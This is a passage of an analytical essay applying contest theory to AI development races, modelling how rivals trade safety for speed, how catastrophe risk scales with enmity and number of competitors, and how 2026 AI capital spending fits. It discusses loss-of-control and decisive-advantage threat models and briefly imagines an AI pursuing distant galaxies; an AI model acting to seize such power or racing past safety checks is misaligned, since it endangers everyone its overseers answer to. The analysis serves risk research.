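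The same essay describes a choice that makes such views look fanatical. One option guarantees a very good society limited to our solar system. The other offers a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe, and extinction otherwise. With 10^22 reachable stars, the second option has an expected value of about 10^17 star systems, so someone with linear values would take the gamble. Most people would probably refuse it, and Forethought acknowledges this as a reason to think value has an upper limit.

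But an upper limit on value does not necessarily make someone satiable. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then everything humanity could do would add only a little to the total. Even a curved value function is approximately linear over such a small range, so someone with this kind of bounded view would compete for distant galaxies just as hard as someone with linear values.

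A moral view is satiable only if it limits the value of the difference humanity makes, and the limit is low enough to reach. Forethought considers such views less plausible, partly because they can rank a gamble above one that offers a better chance of reaching every level of goodness. But this argument is about which moral views are correct, and spending in a contest depends on the views rivals actually hold.

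Even rivals who want few good things for themselves may care about what happens elsewhere. Suppose a rival would be content with one well-run solar system, but thinks suffering is equally bad wherever it occurs, with no limit on how bad the total can be. If it expected its opponent to fill other galaxies with suffering, it would have a reason to compete for all of them. Forethought discusses views like this, which count good and bad things separately. On one natural version, a single bad star system among 10^22 good ones is enough to lose half of all achievable value.

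The value of winning also depends on what the opponent would do with the prize. Two rivals with the same linear values would have little to fight over. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that today's broad agreement on health, wealth and freedom could break down as technology advances. These things serve almost any goal, but people with far more power could pursue their final goals directly, and those may differ. A life designed to maximize pleasure might look very different from one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

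Partial agreement between rivals may do little to reduce their spending. If a rival thought that its opponent's future would be 90 per cent as good as its own, winning would still be worth a tenth of the cosmic endowment. In the example, this would lower V from 10^20 units to 10^19, and a risk-neutral rival would still spend everything it had.

### Uncertainty about values and time

Many people are unsure whether their values are linear or satiable. Forethought illustrates the problem with two plans. A cautious plan has a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of a good society limited to our solar system, and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A risky plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future.

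On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, the solar-system society is worth 0.0001 on Forethought's linear view and 0.8 on its bounded view. If the terrible future is worth −1 on both views, the risky plan scores 0.60 on both, while the cautious plan scores 0.05 on the linear view and 0.77 on the bounded view.

Someone who gives some weight to each view needs a common scale to compare them, and the choice of scale can determine which plan they prefer. Forethought argues that on the most plausible scales, the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. If that is right, a rival that is unsure about its values may act much like one whose values are linear. But the comparison is controversial, and Forethought draws no strong conclusion from it.

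For the prize to be enormous, rivals with linear values must also care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year values 10^20 units arriving in 4,600 years no more than one unit today. Even at the speed of light, it takes more than two million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. At that discount rate, nearly all of the cosmic endowment is worthless, and the prize shrinks to the solar system and a few nearby stars.

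### An average that may not exist

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of the future may be undefined for someone who is risk-neutral, cares equally about all times and places, and adds up the value of every life. If so, no action is better than any other on average for a rival with these views, and the formula that sets a risk-neutral rival's spending at V/4 can't be applied because V is undefined.

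The Pasadena game, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how an average can fail to exist. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gains 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, loses 2 if it comes on the second, gains 8/3 if it comes on the third, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on. In this order, the terms sum to about 0.69, but adding them in a different order can produce any total. Since no order is the correct one, the game has no expected value.

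Wilkinson argues that the far future may have the same problem. In his model, civilisation spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually isolates. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as it is to die out, so the number of clusters has no upper limit. An average year in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad. Extremely good and extremely bad futures are then probable enough that the model's expected value is undefined. Even a tiny probability that the model is correct makes the expected value of the whole future undefined too.

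The reachable universe contains a finite number of stars, so one could object that growth cannot continue forever. Wilkinson replies that this may well be true but that we probably do not know it, and any remaining doubt is enough to cause the problem. The example with two rivals avoids the problem only because it assumes both are certain the prize is 10^20 units.

One solution is to give up risk neutrality and adopt an attitude to risk that gives less weight to extreme outcomes. A rival that did this by capping its utility at a low enough level would spend like a satiable one. Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and add rules for comparing gambles that have no average. He finds that many rules other philosophers have proposed are too weak to compare the options people actually face, but that a stronger one may succeed. A rival that adopted such a rule might still conclude that it should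 spend everything.

This is a problem for the theory more than a reason to expect such rivals to hesitate. A government or an AI could pursue distant galaxies using a rough finite estimate, without asking whether the true average exists.

### Who would stay in the contest

Cautious rivals tend to leave a contest before bold ones do, and a prize of this size makes the effect extreme. In the example, Cornes and Hartley's rule implies that a rival with relative risk aversion γ above 1 drops out once the others together spend 1/(γ − 1) times that rival's wealth. At γ = 2, this threshold equals the rival's wealth. A single risk-neutral opponent with the same wealth can spend that much, so the cautious rival stakes almost nothing and the opponent almost certainly wins.

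Against a cautious rival with γ = 5, the risk-neutral contestant needs to spend only a quarter of its wealth to win the reachable universe, and the rival keeps its savings. A contest with one holder of linear values may therefore use up much less wealth than a contest between two, who would each spend everything.

Greater efficiency does not fully make up for caution. If each unit that the rival at γ = 2 spends counts double, the rival stays in the contest and spends a quarter of its wealth, but it wins only a third of the time.

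Rivals with logarithmic utility are much harder to drive out. Such a rival would leave only if the others together spent about 46 times its wealth. Against a single, equally wealthy, risk-neutral opponent, it still spends 96 per cent of what it owns and wins 49 per cent of the time. The contestants would therefore mainly be rivals with linear values and any others whose utility keeps rising fast enough to make distant galaxies worth the risk.

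This sorting depends on satiable rivals being able to leave the contest safely. A government that wanted only to keep its territory could drop out if it trusted the winner to respect its borders. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break an agreement to divide the prize, even though leaving the government one unit would mean giving up only one part in 10^20. A government that expected this would stay in and spend everything, as would the rivals who wanted the galaxies. Once they were all spending everything, any of them could improve its odds only by taking risks with the prize itself.

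## When rivals spend safety instead of money

A laboratory that has spent its whole budget can still go faster by taking risks. It can test a new system for two weeks instead of two months, or let the system act on its own before anyone understands how it behaves. These shortcuts cost no money, but if the system is powerful enough to kill everyone, the shortcuts put the prize at risk for the laboratory and everyone else.

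Hazard measures accumulated risk. A total hazard of H leaves a survival probability of e^(−H), so a hazard of 0.1 leaves about a 90 per cent chance of survival and a hazard of 1 leaves about 37 per cent. When two rivals each take risks, the total hazard is the sum of their individual hazards.

The two rivals who staked everything they owned on the reachable universe used up only 2 parts in 10^20 of its value, whereas a hazard of 1 destroys 63 per cent of its expected value. For a prize this large, nearly all the dissipation has to come from risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

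### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level enters this probability, because the other teams never finish.

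Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to recklessness. At μ = 1, the least capable team can tie with a fully cautious team of the highest capability by dropping every precaution. At μ = 5, dropping every precaution closes only a fifth of the gap.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to another team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that expects defeat to mean its destruction has an enmity close to 1 even if it does not hate its rival.

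Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 each choose a safety level of one half, and half of such races end in disaster.

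Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. At μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

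Information makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it drops most of its precautions. When capabilities are public and the leader has safety level s and lead Δ, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. It won't do this if the result is worth less to it than the (1 − e)s it gets from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of at most Δ/e. When e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 keeps only a tenth of full safety.

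This also explains why more teams usually mean more danger. When μ = 1, the leader's average lead is a third with two teams but only a sixth with five. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the added danger comes instead from each team's lower chance of winning, since a team that expects to win one time in five suffers the consequences of its own carelessness only one time in five.

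Exceptionally, adding teams lowers the risk of disaster when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take safety risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Ignorance was always safest in the model. Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to ignorance, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

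### Two rivals and a shared hazard

A simpler model, worked out here, makes it easier to compare risk with money. Two equally matched rivals have no money left to spend, and each chooses how much hazard to add, a1 and a2. The first rival's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard, a1/(a1 + a2), just as a contestant's chance is its share of total spending in a Tullock contest at r = 1. Both survive with probability e^(−(a1 + a2)).

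Each rival values its own victory at V, a catastrophe at 0 and the other's victory at βV. In the terms used by Armstrong and colleagues, β is 1 − e. If p is a rival's chance of winning when nothing goes wrong, its expected value is

V × e^(−(a1 + a2)) × [p + β(1 − p)].

A little more hazard makes the term in brackets larger and survival less likely. The rival stops when the two changes cancel out in proportion. Let H be the total hazard, of which each rival adds half. Then p is one half and the bracket equals (1 + β)/2. An extra unit of hazard raises p at the rate 1/(2H), and so raises the bracket at the rate (1 − β)/(2H). It lowers survival at a proportional rate of 1. Setting the proportional gain equal to 1 gives

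H = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

| Value of the other's victory, β | Total hazard | Survival | Dissipation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 72% | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.97 |

At β = 0, each rival adds a hazard of 0.5 and has an 18.4 per cent chance of surviving and winning. If one of them added 0.6 instead, its chance would fall to 18.2 per cent, and if it added 0.4, to 18.1 per cent. If both added almost nothing, each would have nearly a 50 per cent chance. But they cannot keep their hazards that low without some agreement, because a rival that adds even the slightest hazard is certain to win against one that adds none.

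The last column of the table divides the rivals' combined expected loss from catastrophe by the difference between winning and losing. This ratio equals (1 − e^(−H))/H and rises as the rivals become less hostile. At β = 0.9 they have little to fight over and take little risk, but that risk threatens the large value both would keep whoever won, so their expected loss is 97 per cent of what they are fighting over. Two rivals spending money at r = 1 would lose only half, because each pays only its own outlay, whereas here each also bears the risk that the other adds.

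β is negative if a rival considers its opponent's victory worse than a catastrophe, as it might if it expected that opponent to fill other galaxies with suffering. At β = −0.5, the total hazard is 3 and the chance of survival is 5 per cent.

### What cancels out

The prize, V, multiplies every term in the formula for expected value. Doubling it doubles both what a rival gains from better odds of winning and what it loses from a lower chance of survival, so the rival's best choice stays the same. Two companies competing for a market would therefore accept the same hazard as two governments competing for 2 × 10^21 stars, if β were the same for both pairs. At β = 0, the rivals lose 63 per cent of the prize on average. For a prize of 10^20 units, that is about 6 × 10^19 units, compared with the 2 units they could lose by spending money.

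If losing is as bad for a rival as catastrophe, its risk aversion does not affect its choice here either, because only two results matter to it, winning and everything else. A more curved utility function changes how much better winning is, but every rival still wants the highest possible chance of winning. Likewise, when rivals spent money and losers died, cautious and bold rivals both spent everything.

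The result depends more on decisiveness and the number of rivals. With two rivals, the hazard is proportional to r, so at r = 2 and β = 0 survival falls from 37 to 14 per cent. With n rivals at r = 1, the total hazard is

H = (n − 1)(1 − β)/(1 + (n − 1)β).

At β = 0, three rivals survive 14 per cent of the time and five survive 2 per cent. At β = 0.5, the hazard never exceeds 1 however many rivals there are, because even a rival that loses the race still has something to lose.

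### Leaving the loser 1 per cent

Suppose the winner must leave the loser 1 per cent of all resources, and both rivals trust this guarantee. For rivals with linear values, 1 per cent is worth about a hundredth as much as winning. If s is now the loser's share of the resources, the formula for two such rivals simplifies to H = 1 − 2s. The guarantee lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.98 and raises the chance of survival only from 37 to 38 per cent.

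Rivals with satiable values might get 90 per cent of what they want from the same 1 per cent. For them β is about 0.9, and they survive 95 per cent of the time. To make rivals with linear values equally careful, the guarantee would have to give the loser 47 per cent.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds a similar effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where promising to give away part of the winnings works like reducing enmity.

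One satiable rival can make the race much safer even if the other has linear values. If β is 0.9 for one and 0 for the other, the total hazard is 0.1 and they survive 90 per cent of the time. The satiable rival adds little hazard, and its opponent needs to add only a little more to become the likely winner. But the satiable rival wins only one time in eleven, so it must be satisfied with what its opponent leaves it. If it stopped trusting the guarantee, its β would fall to 0 and the chance of survival back to 37 per cent.

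### When only the worst risk counts

In the hazard model, one rival's precautions help even if the other takes none. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted technology. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own version. Looser restrictions make that version more powerful in a Tullock contest, but a catastrophe kills everyone if any version passes an unknown limit.

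A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to the rival's level without adding risk. So in any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose the same level, and the player who cares most about winning determines how safe that level can be. A satiable rival would make no difference here, although it made the race much safer in the hazard model.

Suppose in Polborn's model that dying is ten times as bad as winning is good, both compared with losing and surviving, and that risk rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, two players then accept a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe at r = 3 and a 42 per cent chance at r = 30. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless, because once one player drops all restraint, the others gain nothing by keeping theirs.

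Under these assumptions, a race between two rivals is more dangerous than a race among many. At r = 30, the risk falls from 42 per cent with two players to 32 per cent with five. With more players, a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, but death is just as bad for each of them. In the hazard model, each rival also becomes more careful as others join when catastrophe is this much worse than losing, but their risks add together, so the total still rises. Whether a third competitor makes a race safer therefore depends partly on whether each project creates a separate danger or they all share one, such as an unknown level of capability beyond which no system is controllable.

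The Manhattan Project faced a shared danger. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that an atomic bomb might ignite the ocean or the atmosphere. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity. In the hazard model, that amounts to a β of 1. Compton then agreed to go ahead if the probability was below about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower.

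Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers chose the wrong model before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which a hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated. Rivals who believe they are accepting a 5 per cent risk may likewise be taking a much larger one.

### Racing at an expected loss

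In all of these models, rivals would be safer if they could slow down together. Two recent papers describe rivals who race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed than if nobody had built the technology.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

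If the same total resources are split among more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Polborn's earlier model, in which restraint used no resources, gave the opposite result.

A firm expects to gain by achieving AGI only while the number of firms in the market is below a critical level. Beyond that level, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Firms still race because, as Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026), a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

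Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever finishes first. Finishing first is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, while letting another firm finish first is worth −90. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody will, it would pay up to 70 to finish first.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make a race with few firms safer, because the firms can then spend on safety as well as speed, but they make a race with many firms more dangerous.

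Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, looks at the last step of a race, when two players each have to decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, V its value, D the harm that a catastrophe does to each player and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first expects

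πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to deploy first whenever V is above I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

With π = 0.8, D = 200 and I = 10, players rush to deploy once the system is worth 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only when the system is worth more than 62.5, because its value must also cover the expected harm of 40. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region. If the system is worth 40, a player who deploys it expects to lose 18, but prefers that to an expected loss of 40 if the rival deploys. Someone who cared about both players would wait until the system was worth 112.5, since a catastrophe harms them both.

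If D doubles to 400, the break-even value rises from 62.5 to 112.5 but the players still rush at 12.5, so the suicide region grows. Tan therefore expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow a race, because it might convince both players that D is larger than they had thought without changing the advantage of going first.

The prospect of a worse catastrophe can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 per cent. With D = 200, going first appears to reduce the expected harm from 50 to 40, and this reduction of 10 covers the whole cost of deployment. The player would then deploy a system worth almost nothing to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous.

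Tan's result depends on his assumption that when one player waits, the rival deploys immediately, so the follower faces the same risk as the leader. If the rival also waited, both could use the time for safety research, which makes catastrophe less likely in his model, and the size of D would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

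Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms that can watch each other and respond. *Against racing to AGI* also rejects the idea that racing is best whatever the rival does, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race.

The hazard model also implies a different result for D, because its rivals choose how much risk to take and not just whether to go first. They accept a 5 per cent risk if a catastrophe is worse than losing by ten times as much as winning is better than losing, and a 0.5 per cent risk if it is worse by a hundred times as much. Tan's conclusion therefore fits a final decision about a finished system better than the years of development before it, when each developer can still adjust its precautions.

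### Whether safety really costs speed

All of these models assume that caution slows a developer down or weakens what it builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states explicitly that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. It adds that a race would divert time and money from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. *Against racing to AGI* points out that rapid development also leaves society less time to adapt.

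The argument against this assumption is that an unsafe product is often a bad product. A company cannot sell an AI agent that deletes its customers' files, and making an agent useful may require solving much the same problem as making it obedient. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality, and predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. A reader on the discussion site LessWrong raised a similar objection to Armstrong and colleagues' model in *AI arms race*, arguing that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world.

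The hazard model would leave out precautions that don't slow a rival overall, because a rival would take them anyway. It would keep only hazard that adds speed. If that hazard added very little speed, for example with r at 0.1, two rivals would survive 90 per cent of the time even at β = 0. The model of Armstrong and colleagues also allows for this. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability take no risks once μ reaches 2.

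The objection is weakest for the catastrophes that matter most here. Customers can leave a company whose products often fail in small ways, but they can't learn from experience to avoid a product whose first failure ends civilisation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* itself argues that frontier AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition can therefore make everyday products more reliable while doing little to reduce the hazard in these models.

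### Burning the prize for speed

Rivals could also use up the cosmic endowment without any catastrophe, if nobody controlled it and several groups consumed its matter and energy in a race to settle it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) analyses such a race, in which colonists land at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards stars further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.

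After many generations, only the descendants of the fastest colonists remain at the frontier. Hanson shows that these colonists give up all of their growth for speed. If colonists at the frontier could keep increasing in number, some would leave a little earlier or travel a little further, giving up some of that growth to get ahead of the rest. They would become the new frontier, and this would repeat until no growth was left.

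At that point, on average, only one of the seeds launched from each star survives to start a new colony. If a colony turns its resources into a thousand seeds, 999 are lost. Posner's firms competed away their profits in much the same way when anyone could enter.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns up the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists take whatever supports fast growth and move on, because larger projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, would take too long to benefit them. In a summary from March 1998, Hanson predicted many used-up oases (his word for the places where seeds can settle) and crashed seeds. Much of the endowment could therefore survive the first wave, although slower colonists might later take what was left.

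The prediction requires colonists with varied values, enough independence to act on them, and enough generations for the fastest to take over the frontier. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that a civilisation could instead send probes directly to distant galaxies, which would leave few generations for selection to favour haste. He cites an earlier calculation that a small fraction of one solar system's resources would be enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy if speed did not matter.

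If speed does matter, most of the launch material becomes fuel. Sandberg shows that if a group turns a share f of its material into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. They reach 87 per cent of the speed of light if half the material becomes probes, and 99 per cent if 14 per cent does. A group that wanted to reach everything within range at the same moment, with the most distant probes travelling at almost the speed of light, would keep about 27 per cent as probes and burn the other 73 per cent. But it would burn this material at home, and the distant galaxies would still be intact when the probes arrived.

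Sandberg also considers two groups from the same civilisation. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everything by sending similar probes to the same places slightly faster. If the poorer group concentrates its resources on fewer targets, the richer one can do the same and still win. The poorer group's best hope may be to launch early and in secret, or to gamble on probes that are likely to fail. A failed probe wastes its owner's resources but leaves the destination for others, so these gambles do much less damage than those in a race to build AI.

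A group that expects better technology may also do well to delay its launch, because over a billion light years, travelling faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. How much a race for the stars would use up also depends on coordination. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period, and that without coordination, competition will select for whoever uses resources fastest.

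## How well the model fits AI development

Contest theory assumes a single prize, spending that losers cannot recover, and rivals who want the prize enough to pay for a chance at it. In late 2026, AI development only partly meets each of these conditions.

### Is there one prize?

The race has one prize if an early lead in AI becomes permanent, and a series of smaller prizes if rivals keep catching up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models both possibilities.

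The model has two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower imitates and invests, but the gaps also widen one another. Better AI gets more use, and use generates data and experience that improve it. Income from AI pays for more hardware, which lets the leader run more AI. AI may also speed up AI research, so that a lead in quality widens by itself.

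Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which these feedbacks outweigh catch-up, so the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. This is a weaker condition than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

When hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, a lead grows if the product of the two feedback rates between quality and use exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates. Suppose that the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20 per cent a year without feedback, so the product of the catch-up rates is 0.04. If each unit of lead in quality adds 0.1 units a year to the lead in use, and each unit of lead in use adds the same amount to the lead in quality, the product of the feedback rates is 0.01 and the lead shrinks by about 10 per cent a year. If both feedback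 rates are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows by about 10 per cent a year, however small it was at first.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the economies were converging. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead was growing slowly and averaged only about 30 per cent after 20 years.

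These shares depend heavily on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included AI that speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma drew the value for this effect from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in more than 60 per cent of draws. Any positive value makes a lead grow.

The model is more informative about when a follower could still resist. In one scenario, the follower starts to obstruct the leader's access to hardware and supply chains once the leader's income is five times its own. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest obstruction prevented that gap in 93 per cent of those without self-improving AI, but only 12 per cent of those with it. Whether the race is winner-take-all therefore depends mostly on whether AI research becomes self-reinforcing.

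So far, followers have stayed close. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 93 days behind, meaning that a proprietary model had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has shown no steady trend since 2024. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

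Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also finds a lag of about four months. The gap is wider in computer security, which matters more to a state that fears subjection. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model in that field with earlier proprietary frontier models.

However, the leaders' advantage can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla measures ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, their tasks would be 4.6 times as long. At present the lead seems to be shrinking, since Mozilla estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months.

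All these comparisons cover public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparisons also measure only the first of Sytsma's three gaps. A country whose best model is three months behind could be much further behind in hardware.

Close followers reduce the value of first place. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open models can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If such models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, the leaders' profit margins could collapse. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy, but he says this depends on how hard and expensive it is to catch up with the best models. For now, catching up seems fairly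 easy, and the prize for being first is a few months of better sales.

### Do losers lose their outlays?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the companies' forecasts for the whole year:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
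|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

This is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The total includes some assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out every other company.

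In a contest model, a company's outlay counts only the money it cannot recover if it loses. Suppose a company spends $7 billion on a data centre and $3 billion on researchers and training runs, then falls permanently behind. If it can sell the data centre for $5 billion and earn $1 billion from its outdated model, it has lost $4 billion of the $10 billion it spent. It would lose more if several companies gave up and tried to sell their data centres at the same time.

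Long contracts make spending harder to recover. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to buy $518 billion of computing capacity and could cancel little of it. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will owe this money whether or not it leads, though it may be able to use or resell the capacity. Rivals can also see such commitments, which are hard to reverse, and moves of that kind raised total spending in Hinnosaar's sequential contests.

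### Why total investment does not measure dissipation

Much of the spending supports services that customers pay for. Miller (2026) reports strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice its $8.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

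Reported losses can be as misleading as reported investment about how much a company has staked in a race. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion over six months, but the company's cash flow in that period was positive, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares because its share value had risen. Dina likewise attributes $34 billion of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025 to an accounting charge.

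One can separate productive spending from purely competitive spending by asking what a single owner of all the laboratories would still buy. It would build data centres for paying customers and fund research that improved its products. It would not train five similar models at once, pay extra for one laboratory to get chips a month before another, or have its laboratories bid against each other for researchers.

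The test overstates the waste somewhat, because some duplication brings lower prices than a single owner would charge and may bring a wider variety of ideas. Mozilla finds that the best open model scores three points below the leading closed model and costs 60 per cent as much.

Research that spreads is harder to classify because its motive and its effect can differ. A company may release a model's weights only to weaken a rival, but everyone else can then build on the model. By contrast, the secret, duplicated research in Tullock's patent example added nothing.

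Some competitive spending does not use up resources. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and laboratories bid its price up to $40,000, the extra $30,000 is a transfer from the buyer to the chipmaker, not a cost to the world as a whole. Posner assumed there were no such windfalls, but they are likely when laboratories all want the same AI chips and researchers at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that $500 billion of this year's $730 billion in spending serves customers, $100 billion pays for things a single owner would also have bought, and $50 billion is windfall profit for suppliers. Competition would then have used up the remaining $80 billion. The true figure could be several times larger or smaller, because companies do not report their spending in these categories.

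Calculating a dissipation ratio from that figure also requires the value of the prize. The ratio is 8 per cent if $80 billion is spent on a first place worth $1 trillion, but practically zero if first place brings control of the reachable universe. Investment figures omit any risks that rivals take with the prize itself.

### Who is competing, and for what

Companies answer to investors, who can spread their money across many companies and so may tolerate a large risk in any one of them. This makes a company closer to risk-neutral about money than a person is. But investors also want their returns soon, and a company run strictly for them would pay almost nothing for another galaxy, because the returns would come far too late. Chang reports that investors are already watching for returns on the spending.

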